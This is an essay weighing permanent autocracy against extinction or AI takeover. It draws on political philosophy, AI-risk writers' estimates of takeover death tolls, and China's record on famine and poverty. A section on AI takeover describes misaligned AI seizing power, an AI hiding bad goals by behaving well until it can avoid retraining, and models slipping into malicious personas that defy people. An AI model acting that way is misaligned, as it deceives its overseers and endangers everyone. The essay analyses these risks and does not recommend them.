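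Althaus agreed with Clare that a totalitarian regime is unlikely to control most of humanity's future, but he was more worried about one controlling a sizeable part of it. He thought there might be a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would do so and cause vast suffering indefinitely. Clare had expected most other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower, but Althaus pointed out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China and Iran do to some extent now. He guessed that autocracies produce 20–25% of world output and suggested, as a naive projection, that they might end up with a similar share of the future. He was unsure how much people would suffer there, since most people in China, apart from political prisoners and the Uyghurs, are probably doing fairly well.

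That last remark raises a problem for all these estimates, which may not cover a prosperous autocracy. For Caplan, a totalitarian state has an all-embracing ideology, tries to remake human nature, and uses terror because people don't want to change. He says China stopped being totalitarian after Mao, although it remained a dictatorship, and that many authoritarian regimes give their people reasonable prosperity and happiness. The light-touch autocracy, where people can protest and joke about the ruler, clearly falls outside his definition. The repressive one falls inside it if the state wants to change what people believe, and perhaps outside it if the ruler only wants to stay in power. Caplan also allows for a docile version, like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which drugs or genetic engineering make people want to do what the government asks. That state could be totalitarian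 even if it were rich and almost free of violence.

Clare's definition is "complete, enforced subservience of the entire populace to the state". The repressive autocracy probably meets it even if its hospitals are excellent, but the light-touch one does not. A reader of the posted copy pointed out that the definition might also fail to cover a state that gave some freedom to millions of its own people while enslaving or torturing 95% of humanity.

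Ord's test is harder to apply, because "little or no value" could mean little in itself or little compared with what people might have achieved. A world of healthy, comfortable people has plenty of value in itself but might have very little compared with the best possible future. But the EA Forum entry points out that a classical utilitarian could say the same of a world where everybody lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries and never progressed further. By that comparison, a comfortable democracy that stopped improving would also be a dystopia, however free its citizens were. Ord's category of enforced dystopia also requires that only some people want the regime, so if most of the ruler's subjects were content, their world would be a desired dystopia, if it were a dystopia at all.

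These writers' verdict of "worse than extinction" should not be applied to a rich autocracy. When Caplan wrote that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", he had in mind the world of George Orwell's *1984*, where fear, rage and cruelty have replaced ordinary pleasures.

Permanent autocracy is worse than temporary autocracy if people's lives under it are bad. But if their lives are worth living, it is better on balance that they and their descendants have more years of them. Permanent autocracy would still remove the chance of something better, but that is a huge loss only if a free society would have kept improving. Someone who rejects the argument that freedom helps to correct mistakes therefore has less reason to fear permanence.

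Comfort could also make lock-in more likely. Caplan notes that authoritarian regimes have lasted longer than totalitarian ones, partly because their officials can travel abroad without becoming very disillusioned. A ruler who kept people rich would give the next generation of leaders even less reason to change anything.

### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks that having a master is bad in itself. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he recalls that the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. A slave with a kind master might never be whipped and might spend each day much as he liked, but he would still need his master's permission. In *Just freedom*, published in Prospect, Pettit says that free people do not live under another person's power "even if that other person is really nice" to them. He calls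 this "freedom as non-domination".

One of Pettit's examples is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do nearly anything she wants, but under the law and custom of the time he could forbid any of it. Pettit's informal test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Under a light-touch autocracy, the woman of ninety could look her neighbours in the eye this way, but not the ruler.

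The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tyrants and their subjects among the standard cases of domination, and reports that some philosophers would reject a theory that couldn't explain these cases. It adds that domination comes in degrees. An autocrat whom nobody can remove, and whose police never disobey, would dominate people about as completely as one person can.

Critics doubt that power can make anyone less free if its holder never uses it. The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who is strong and clever enough to enslave the people living nearby but hates the idea and goes off to live alone in the hills. In Kramer's view, freedom depends on how probable interference is, so these people are as free as they would be without the giant, who will almost certainly leave them alone.

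The giant is a good counterexample to the claim that power alone destroys freedom, but he is not much like the autocrat. Even the light-touch ruler forbids rebellion, stops people from organising to replace him and decides which other laws they live under, so the chance that he will interfere with someone who wants a different government is close to 100%. Pettit and Kramer would disagree about a subject who never wants anything the ruler forbids.

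Another objection is that nobody could ever be free by Pettit's standard. In any democracy, a large enough group of citizens could band together and strip somebody of their rights, so everyone lives at the mercy of everyone else. Defenders can answer that such a group would have to organise, win over officials and get past the courts, while the autocrat only has to give an order. The answer works, but it makes freedom depend on how hard it is to abuse power, which brings Pettit's view closer to Kramer's.

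Pettit also compares his ideal with a rival, non-subordination, under which it is wrong to rank one person beneath another. The woman's situation violates both ideals, since she is subject to the ruler's will and permanently beneath him. Neither ideal determines how much weight this wrong should have against decades of extra life, so someone could agree that the ruler wrongs her every day and still think she is lucky to have been born there.

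### Liberty once people are rich enough

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. He argued that they would put a set of basic liberties first, including freedom of speech and conscience, freedom from arbitrary arrest, and the right to vote and hold office. Under those principles, a society may limit a basic liberty only to protect liberty itself, so it may not trade the vote for any increase in income.

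Rawls made an exception for poor societies. Where conditions don't yet allow people to exercise the basic liberties effectively, a government may restrict those liberties, but only as far as it must to prepare the way for a free society. He reasoned that extra money matters less as people's basic wants are met, while their interest in running their own lives grows. Past a certain level of wealth, he thought, it would be irrational to accept less liberty in return for more money.

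An autocrat with superintelligence could lift everyone far above that level, for example by paying each person $50,000 a year. He could not then claim that freedom had to wait until people had enough to eat, so on Rawls's view the same wealth that makes the regime attractive would remove its excuse for denying people freedom.

In a 1973 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart questioned the priority Rawls gave to liberty. He suggested that people might reasonably give up political rights that brought them little benefit, and accept authoritarian government, if they had good reason to expect a great advance in prosperity. Rawls later admitted that his original argument had a gap, and he rebuilt it on a conception of citizens as free and equal people who can form and revise their own idea of a good life and cooperate on fair terms. The new argument is harder to attack with facts about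 what people want, but it will not persuade a reader who doesn't already think of citizens in that way.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls described "benevolent absolutisms", which are close to the light-touch autocracy. They respect human rights but give their members no meaningful part in political decisions. He did not consider them well-ordered societies, but he accepted that they had a right to defend themselves. He reserved harsher treatment for aggressive states and for those that violate human rights. So even for Rawls, one state without political freedom could be much better than another. We also can't infer from his rule about liberty and income whether a benevolent absolutism would be worse than no society at all.

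### "Asian values"

Some Asian leaders argued in the 1990s that ideas like Rawls's were Western preferences that other societies had no obligation to adopt. Lee Kuan Yew, who had been Singapore's prime minister for three decades, told *Foreign Affairs* in 1994 that Westerners had let individual freedom grow at the expense of an orderly society. In the East, he said, people put a well-ordered society first so that everyone could enjoy their freedom. The Bangkok Declaration, which Asian governments adopted in 1993, accepted that human rights are universal but asked others to bear in mind regional differences in history, culture and religion.

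This position combines an economic claim with a cultural one. The economic claim is that poor countries grow faster under authoritarian rule. Even if that was true of Singapore in 1965, it would be irrelevant to a country where machines had already made everyone rich. The cultural claim could still apply however rich the country became, since people who value harmony and respect for authority might continue to value them.

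The Indian economist Amartya Sen answered both claims in his 1997 lecture *Human Rights and Asian Values* and in *Development as Freedom* (1999). On growth, he found that the case for authoritarian rule relied on a few selected countries and that broader statistical comparisons didn't support it. Botswana, for example, had grown very fast as a democracy. On culture, he wrote that Asia holds about 60% of the world's people and has no single set of values. The Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar defended religious tolerance, Akbar at a time when the Inquisition was still active in Europe. Confucius advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offended him. Many Western thinkers, including Plato, preferred order to liberty.

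Sen also objected that governments claimed their citizens didn't care about political rights while preventing those citizens from disagreeing in public. The governments may have been right, but their claims were poor evidence of what citizens wanted. An autocrat's assurances about what his people want would be no better as evidence.

Sen holds that political freedom has value in itself and also helps people get governments to listen, for example about famine. It also lets people argue in public, which is often how they work out what they need, so some of their preferences don't exist until they have had the argument. A superintelligent adviser could read everyone's mind perfectly and still not find views that they would have formed only in a free debate. It might be able to predict those views, but the ruler would then be acting on opinions that he had stopped people from forming. Goldstein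 and Salib make a similar point about markets, where some information exists only once buyers see prices and choose.

### Preferring the end of the world

If living without freedom is bad enough, it might seem better for the world to end than for an autocrat to win. The pseudonymous blogger Tetraspace considers this idea in *Alignment to Evil* (2026). She supports a worldwide halt to superintelligence research because she expects that continuing it would kill everyone. But governments, some of them authoritarian, would have to set up the halt and decide how it ended. An autocrat could take over the project that eventually built a safe superintelligence and have it serve him.

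She doesn't think anyone can rely on autocrats failing to make AI safe. The argument that they would fail is that safety work requires people to deliver bad news, and a ruler who fires them for it will die along with everyone else. But Stalin, who backed Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity and damaged Soviet farming, also hired competent nuclear physicists and got his bomb. People who badly want humanity to survive might even serve an autocrat loyally, for fear that he would otherwise hire someone incompetent, and their work would give him control of the world.

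Tetraspace points out that a halt can't work without the Chinese Communist Party, which would have to stop research in China, so insisting now that a halt exclude authoritarians could doom it. She then asks whether she would rather let the world end than run the risk. She has no power to end it, but she notes that she could make that very slightly more likely, for example by telling people to donate to charities other than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for the halt.

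She backs away from the idea because it seems too clever to her and "sounds a lot like deciding the fates of a lot of people". She also thinks nobody has to decide yet. People who oppose authoritarian rule will keep opposing it during the halt. By the time anyone is ready to build superintelligence, they will know more than she does and may be in a stronger position, and there might not be any authoritarians left.

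Tetraspace's essay leaves open whether life under an autocrat would be better than extinction. Her case for waiting is strong while nobody has superintelligence, but waiting would not help people whose ruler already had it. Her worry about deciding for others applies in both situations. Billions of people might prefer a comfortable life without political freedom to no life at all, and someone who ended the world to spare them would give them even less say than the autocrat did.

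## The view that an AI takeover might be no worse

Someone who dreads permanent rule by an autocrat could think an AI takeover would be no worse, without wishing for human extinction. An AI that seized power might leave people alive, and it might even treat them better than a human autocrat would.

Tom Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He works at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. He tentatively leans towards the view that it would be worse for one person or a small group to use AI to take over the world than for AI to take over by itself.

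### Which humans and which AI systems would seize power

Davidson starts from the premise that current AI models behave better than most people. He calls them humble, open-minded, cooperative and kind, and attributes this to their training. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people still benefit from selfishness during their lives because nobody can read their thoughts or watch them all day. AI models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of malice, but developers then reward them for answers that seem helpful and kind. Developers can also monitor a model far more closely than society can monitor a person. Davidson accepts that developers may end up rewarding a superhuman AI for fooling them, but he still expects AI systems to get far more reward for good behaviour than any human ever has.

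Most people never try to take over the world, and most AI systems might not either, so comparing the average person with the average AI system doesn't show much about which takeover would be worse. Davidson pictures a spread of possible values, from terrible to excellent. Human values are fairly well known, since most people like love, games and friendship, but nobody knows what future AI systems will care about. The AI spread is therefore wider, so even if AI systems have better values on average, those that seize power could have worse values than the people who do. Suppose that both sets of values follow bell curves, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI systems. If only those below −2 seize power, the people who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

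Davidson then partly retracts this picture. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on whether they accept limits, such as the law, other people's property and, in an AI's case, human correction. A saint who accepted no limits might take over to do good. So a takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI obedient, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals, since obedience may be harder to train. If obedience and decent goals were unrelated, the AI systems that seized power in the example would still average 1. Davidson doesn't go that far, and expects a takeover to be moderately bad news about an AI's goals.

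Davidson also thinks the humans who seize power would be worse than most people. They are likely to be self-obsessed, manipulative or callous, and some would be sadistic or want revenge. An AI with strange goals would have no such motives, and its developers would try not to train cruelty into it. Davidson allows that many ruthless people act that way to get ahead, and that they might behave better once they ruled a world of plenty, much as Alexander argues. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid the enormous blunders that human rulers make. This advantage is smaller when the autocrat has superintelligence, because he can ask his own AI for advice.

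All this fits a lone usurper better than an established government. The Chinese Communist Party already rules China, so its leader would not need a coup to get hold of a Chinese superintelligence. The party would have promoted that leader over several decades, which probably selects for ruthlessness but also for getting along with colleagues. It's hard to say how that compares with the people Davidson has in mind. His argument applies more clearly to thieves. One LessWrong reply to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* pointed out that people willing and able to steal an AI from a large company are probably worse than the people who run the company. But even a party that already rules at home would be seizing power abroad if it used superintelligence to subdue other countries.

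80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks AI takeover first among the world's problems and human power grabs among the most pressing. This doesn't directly contradict Davidson, since a problem can rank higher for being more likely, even if it would do less damage.

### Whether the good behaviour would last

Davidson himself has doubts about the training. Developers are running out of internet text, so he expects future models to spend most of their later training on tasks that a program can score, such as games, software and AI research. For example, a model might attempt a mathematical proof a thousand times, and the developer would then train it on the ten attempts that a program had marked correct. This kind of scoring rewards making steady progress, using resources well and skipping anything the task doesn't strictly need. Though none of these habits is cruel, an AI that carried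 them into a takeover might fill the future with something that no human would value.

He still expects such an AI to care somewhat about being helpful and honest, and so to produce a good deal that people would value. As a remedy, he suggests that developers could train a coding model in a simulated company, instead of having it work alone on scored tasks, and sometimes grade how it treats its colleagues and customers.

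Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that Davidson would be right if alignment turned out to be easy and wrong if it turned out to be hard. Hubinger expected the shift towards training on outcomes to make alignment much harder. Davidson asked whether this changed how bad a takeover would be, or only how likely. Hubinger thought it changed both, because the difficulty of alignment affects which goals an AI ends up with as well as whether it acts on them.

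Another commenter disputed Davidson's claim that AI systems would care about things humans can recognise. Neural networks often learn a goal that correlated with the intended one during training. In a well-known example, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Someone replied that "find rulers" is a wrong goal but an understandable one. The commenter conceded this, but guessed that the mistaken goals of more complex systems would be harder to put into human terms.

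Good behaviour during training may also reveal very little about an AI's goals. A capable AI with terrible goals would have good reason to behave well until it could take over, because its developers would otherwise retrain it. Its record would look the same as a kind AI's. Several people argued about whether Claude is kind or only plays a kind character. One said that the difference doesn't matter if it plays the character in every situation. Another replied that nothing in its training resembles having just taken over the world.

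Research gives Davidson's premise some support, at least for ordinary use. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, compared with 37% for people. But in a repeated version, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single betrayal. The models also had no money at stake and nothing to spend it on, so they gave up nothing by cooperating.

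The failures are more worrying. John Clark Levin, who writes about AI on LessWrong, argued in 2026 that when models defy people, they have usually slipped into a delusional or knowingly malicious persona. If he is right, models can be kinder than most people nearly all the time and still be dangerous, because a takeover would probably come from one of the exceptions. His argument also weakens the claim that cruelty is mainly a human risk, since an AI with no natural spite could still act out a spiteful character.

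### How many people would die

Davidson's essay is mostly about how well the new ruler would use the future, but a person alive at the time would first want to know whether she would survive.

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies ways to control AI systems that may be misaligned, guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, averaging over the ways it could go. He also guesses that there is about a 25% chance that everyone would die. He warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic very speculative. He counts some things as death that doctors would not, such as rewiring people's brains against their will until they are effectively someone else.

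The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial growth. AI systems that built factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere, and people would die as a by-product. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

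Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to spare people at 85%. He sees a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. The AI might be in too much of a hurry, or several AI systems might be in a race in which none could risk slowing down. It might also never get round to it, as people often fail to do easy things that they care about only a little. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that people survive the expansion. Greenblatt raises this slightly, partly because the AI might care a lot, which leaves a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

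People could also die in the takeover itself. An AI only somewhat stronger than humanity might release a pandemic to stop anyone fighting back, and failed takeover attempts by other AI systems could kill many people. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial growth hasn't already caused extinction, takeover attempts kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Finally, an AI might want people dead or drastically altered, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training. He gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone.

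The chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%, which he rounds up. In the remaining 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die from all causes together:

expected share of people who die = 25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

This average covers very different outcomes. In a quarter of takeovers nobody survives, while in the rest about two-thirds of people do.

His estimates have also changed. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He later cut that to about 20%. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he said he had become slightly less optimistic again, and raised the chance of industrial growth killing most people to perhaps 35%. He doesn't think these differences should change what people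 do, since a takeover would be terrible whether it killed 25% of people or 90%.

Levin thinks a middling death toll is unlikely. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and either they would stop the AI or it would have a reason to kill them all. Defences also tend to hold until they fail all at once. Hospitals, for instance, keep deaths down in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill about 35% or 50% of the passengers.

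He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover all futures with superintelligence, including those where nothing goes wrong. If AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die.

That last figure seems to depend on what he counts as a takeover. It is 89% if takeovers are exactly the 37% of futures in which more than 1% of people die, and if half of humanity dies in the middle cases. But an AI could presumably seize power without killing many people. If a further 10% of futures were bloodless takeovers, the expected toll would fall to about 70%. So part of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may come from defining takeover differently, though Levin's figure would still be well above 50%.

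Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Soares works, both expect everyone to die, as they say in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that an AI which doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends tends to kill them "as a side effect". He gives more specific reasons in his 2023 essay. The AI could burn the biosphere for energy. If it enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so killing them could be easier than watching them forever.

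Christiano, who wrote the definition of intent alignment, replied to Soares that billions of deaths were about 50% likely, not 99%. He thought the most likely cause was war between AI systems, in which a side that stopped to protect people might lose. He thought it less likely that an AI would care nothing about people and kill them for a trivial gain.

### Whether slight goodwill would be enough

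This disagreement closely resembles the one about generous autocrats. Alexander expects people to live well because a ruler with superintelligence could make them all comfortable with a few per cent of output, so he would need only a little goodwill. Greenblatt expects many people to survive a takeover because sparing them would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Anyone who accepts Alexander's argument because sharing would require so little should take Greenblatt's seriously too.

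However, an AI or a ruler that could easily help people won't necessarily do so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky calculates that leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to. The same is true of a ruler with obedient machines, so the two cases differ mainly in how safely anyone can assume that the AI or the ruler wants to help.

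It is fairly safe to assume that a human ruler would keep other people alive. He grew up among people and probably loves a few of them. One commenter on Davidson's essay argued that, once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other people, even if only to make them cower. That gives a dictator a reason to keep his subjects alive, but not to keep them happy. Another commenter thought a dictator might prefer AI companions who were funnier and more attractive than any human. Even then, he would need air and a bearable climate, so he could not boil the oceans without endangering himself, as an AI could.

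An AI might have picked up some concern for people from human writing or from its training. Christiano thinks this is quite likely, because minds with messy goals tend to care slightly about many things. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more on preserving nature or on respecting gods they don't believe in. But humans are the only known example of such minds, and they evolved while depending on one another.

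Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that slight concern for humans would help even if an AI had it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way. An AI that wanted people to get what they wish for might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. One that wanted to preserve humans might edit them first, as people might edit parasites out of nature if they could. A human ruler could also get things wrong, but he already knows roughly what a good life is for a human being without anyone having to specify it.

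Christiano answers that someone who wants to help a weaker creature will normally try something else if they see that it hates the help. An AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human welfare to notice that people don't want to die. This seems right about survival, but it is less reassuring about whether people's lives would be good. They might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up in a situation they would have refused at the start.

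The form the concern takes also matters. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and who therefore buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that cared slightly about people could likewise decide, every time, that it had a better use for the Earth. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different sort of caring, in which the AI sets aside a billionth of its resources for people however rich it becomes. Humans often do something like this, partly because they value each additional unit of the same thing less. A ruler's thousandth palace adds very little to his life, so he has money to spare. An AI that wanted as many computers as possible might never have resources to spare, because it could always use them to build more.

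Much of Greenblatt's optimism doesn't depend on the AI's own goodwill. He guessed that about 60% of his case for a motive to spare humans came from trade. Aliens might one day reward the AI for having kept humans alive, or the AI might spare them because it predicted that distant civilisations would reward AI systems that did so, even if the two never made contact. He later estimated a roughly 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend one ten-billionth of its resources on people. Few people would be reassured by a 35% chance that an autocrat cared whether his subjects lived, even if outsiders might also reward him for sparing them.

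An established autocrat is also already in power, so he doesn't have to do anything drastic to keep ruling his subjects, though he might to conquer other countries. A misaligned AI would have to take over first. Coup leaders usually avoid mass killing because they want a population to rule and other countries to trade with, and Greenblatt hopes AI systems would also find bloodless methods safer. Several commenters replied that an AI would need neither subjects nor trading partners, and that killing nearly everyone would remove its only intelligent opponents.

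These differences make it much harder to assume goodwill from an AI than from an autocrat, but an autocrat could still be crueler in some cases. A ruler who hates a minority may deliberately hurt it, while an AI that cares about nothing human would have no reason to keep anyone alive in misery.

### Life for the survivors

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a takeover that people might survive in comfort. It argues that superintelligent AI would have no use for human labour, and so no reason to exploit people as farmers exploit animals. By giving humanity even a small share of its resources, the AI could make people's lives about as good as possible. People would lose nearly everything else, including almost all of the roughly 4 billion galaxies that their descendants might have settled. The essay says this outcome depends on the AI having at least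 a little goodwill.

Other survivors might be much worse off. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might put them in shelters while it wrecked the planet, or scan their brains and keep them as software. The ninety-year-old woman could therefore survive a takeover and get better medicine than any autocrat would give her, or spend the rest of her life in a shelter.

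She would have no say over her rulers in either case. One commenter on Davidson's essay imagined a future version of Claude governing the world for a fixed term, after which humanity could keep it, replace it or do without it. But that AI would be leading an elected government. After a takeover, nobody could vote the AI out, and it might not hold a formal office at all.

She could still have considerable everyday liberty. Jokes and protests would threaten a secure AI as little as they would a secure autocrat, and the AI might not care what people believed. It would presumably forbid people to build a rival superintelligence, since Soares gives that danger as a reason for it to kill them. But it could enforce the ban without killing anyone. Another commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that providing several superintelligent police officers for every human being would use almost none of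 the AI's resources.

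## What China's record shows about living standards, health and lifespan

No ruler has ever commanded a superintelligence, so forecasts of how such a ruler would treat people rest mostly on argument. But the Chinese Communist Party, which writers on this subject worry about most, has a long record. It has governed China since 1949 without facing an election it could lose, and in that time it has done ordinary people a lot of material good and a lot of material harm.

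By the United Nations' estimate, a child born in China in 1950 could expect to live about 44 years. Life expectancy had reached 66 by 1978, two years after Mao Zedong died, and 77 by 2019, according to *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022), a joint study by the World Bank and the Development Research Center, which advises China's cabinet. The latest official figure is 79.25 years, about the same as in the United States, according to Xinhua's *Average life expectancy of Chinese reaches 79.25 years in 2025* (2026). Infant deaths fell from 52 per thousand births in 1978 to 6.8 in 2019. The National Health Commission's *China reports record-low child mortality rates in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 3.8, though China's official figures for infant deaths have tended to be slightly lower than the World Bank's.

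About 22 years of the 35-year gain in life expectancy came before market reform began in 1978. Most of the economic growth came afterwards. Output per person grew by an average of 8.2% a year from 1978 to 2020, a 27-fold increase. It reached 99,665 yuan (about $13,950) in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

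Disposable income averaged 43,377 yuan per person, about 44% of output per person, and the median was 36,231 yuan. Much of the rest went to investment, company profits and public services, including schools and clinics that households use. The poorest fifth of people averaged 10,150 yuan each for the year, or just under $4 a day at market exchange rates, though that buys more in China than $4 would in America. The richest fifth had about ten times as much.

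### What each poverty line buys

China is usually said to have lifted 800 million people out of poverty. That figure uses a poverty line of $1.90 a day in 2011 prices, adjusted for the cost of living to represent what $1.90 would buy in the United States. The World Bank study found that 88.1% of Chinese people were below this line in 1981 and 0.3% in 2018. China accounted for almost three-quarters of the worldwide fall in extreme poverty.

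The World Bank has since raised the line to $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, in its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025). It based the figure on the median national poverty line among 23 low-income countries, Burkina Faso's $3.04. A person at this line can meet basic needs for food, clothing and shelter by the standards of the world's poorest countries. The line is well below the cost of a healthy diet, according to Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2026), and the comparable American poverty line is about $27 a day.

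Raising the poverty line made China's progress look larger, because it added more people to the count of the poor for 1990 than for recent years. The World Bank says in its overview page, *China*, that the country had eradicated extreme poverty by 2020. But 15.2% of its people, more than 200 million, still lived on less than $8.30 a day in 2024. In 2026, experts quoted by Semafor urged Beijing to judge itself by the $8.30 line.

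| Line, per person | What it represents | Share of people below it in China |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 a day (2011 prices) | The older line for extreme poverty | 88.1% in 1981, 0.3% in 2018 |
| $3.00 a day (2021 prices) | Typical national line in the poorest countries | Close to none by 2020 |
| $4.20 a day (2021 prices) | Typical line in lower-middle-income countries | Close to none by 2020 |
| $8.30 a day (2021 prices) | Typical line in upper-middle-income countries | 15.2% in 2024 |
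| 2,300 yuan a year (2010 prices) | China's own line, for rural people only | 97.5% in 1978, 0.6% in 2019 |
| Local cost of a subsistence basket | Enough food, clothing, heat and shelter to survive | 5.6% on average in 1981–90, 68% in 1995, 5.4% in 2018 |

The last row differs greatly from the others. The World Bank compares purchasing power using prices across the whole economy, including air fares and restaurant meals. *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China* (Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel, 2023) uses estimates based on the cost of what a poor person has to buy: 2,100 calories a day with some protein and fat, a little clothing and heating, and three square metres of housing. Price controls kept these necessities very cheap in the early 1980s, so almost everyone in China could afford them, while half of Indians could not. The government then freed prices and sold off state companies.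 By these estimates, poverty rose sharply in the early 1990s and by 2018 had only fallen back to its 1980s level.

The low figure for the 1980s fits the health data, since a country where 88% of people were destitute would be unlikely to have a life expectancy of 66. However, the state rationed food, so people couldn't always buy as much as they could afford. The figure for 1995 is harder to believe because it implies that the basket became nearly eight times as expensive in five years. Most poor people in China were also farmers, who grew much of their own food and could earn more when grain prices rose, and child deaths and stunting kept falling during the 1990s. Probably, Chinese people in 1980 had very little money but were much better fed and cared for than their incomes suggest.

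### The Great Leap Forward famine

In 1958 Mao set out to industrialise China within a few years. The state moved tens of millions of peasants out of farming and put the rest into communes, where they ate in shared kitchens and earned nothing extra for working harder. Harvests fell sharply. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of the death toll ranging from 16.5 million to 45 million, or about 2.5% to 7% of the population. The range is wide because demographers have to estimate how many deaths officials never registered, and they disagree about how many people would have died anyway.

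China had enough food to prevent the famine. Meng and colleagues calculated that after the government had taken its share, the countryside held almost three times as much food as its people needed to avoid mass starvation. But the food was in the wrong places, because the state fixed each region's grain quota in advance from past harvests and took a larger share from more fertile regions.

This could starve the most productive farmers. Suppose one county expects to grow 400 kg of grain per person and the state plans to take 200 kg, while a less productive county expects 250 kg and the state plans to take 50 kg. Each should keep 200 kg per person. If both harvests then fall by 30% and the quotas stay the same, the more productive county keeps 80 kg per person and the other keeps 125 kg. In the real famine, death rates were higher in places that grew more grain per person. Meng and colleagues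 attribute 32–43% of the deaths to this way of setting quotas.

The government could have changed the quotas if it had known what was happening, but local officials were competing to report implausibly large harvests (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*). By September 1958, officials in Guangdong were claiming a rice yield equivalent to about 450 tonnes per hectare, more than a hundred times what a good field produced. All 22 provinces with available figures overstated their harvests that year, and Shandong reported about four times its true output. Mao began to worry about how to use the supposed surplus and suggested planting less. In 1959, the area sown with grain fell by about a tenth, while grain exports rose to a record 4.16 million tonnes.

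Fan and colleagues tested who knew about the famine by looking at where each level of government sent grain. Provincial officials were already returning more grain to hungry villages in 1959, so they must have known. Beijing's transfers between provinces showed no sign of favouring the hungriest ones until 1961, by which time more than 15 million people had died. Once national relief began, deaths fell to about two million that year, even though villages had less food on average than in either of the two previous years. Beijing had no other source that could have corrected the false reports it received. The state had abolished grain markets, so shortages could not show up as rising prices. Newspapers printed the same false reports, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw.

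But the leadership had helped to create its own ignorance. According to *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017), it gave most counties grain-yield targets, all of which seem to have been unrealistically high. It also promoted enthusiasts and purged officials who urged caution. When Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the campaign in summer 1959, Mao dismissed him and pressed on, and the worst year of the famine followed. An honest AI adviser might not have changed Mao's mind either.

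False reporting continued after Mao. After China abruptly dropped its Covid restrictions in December 2022, the government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. A 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in two months. But even that estimate was well under half of America's toll for the whole pandemic, relative to population, because the restrictions had kept the virus out until most people could get a vaccine.

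### China's famine and India's ordinary years

India is the obvious democracy to compare with China, because in 1950 both were very poor and mostly rural, with hundreds of millions of people. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen pointed out that India had had no famine like the Great Leap famine since independence, but that its death rate in normal years was much higher than China's. In the 1980s it was about 12 per thousand, compared with about 7 in China. Applied to India's 781 million people, the difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. So roughly every eight years, more Indians died because they lacked the food and medical care that Chinese people had than had died in the whole famine.

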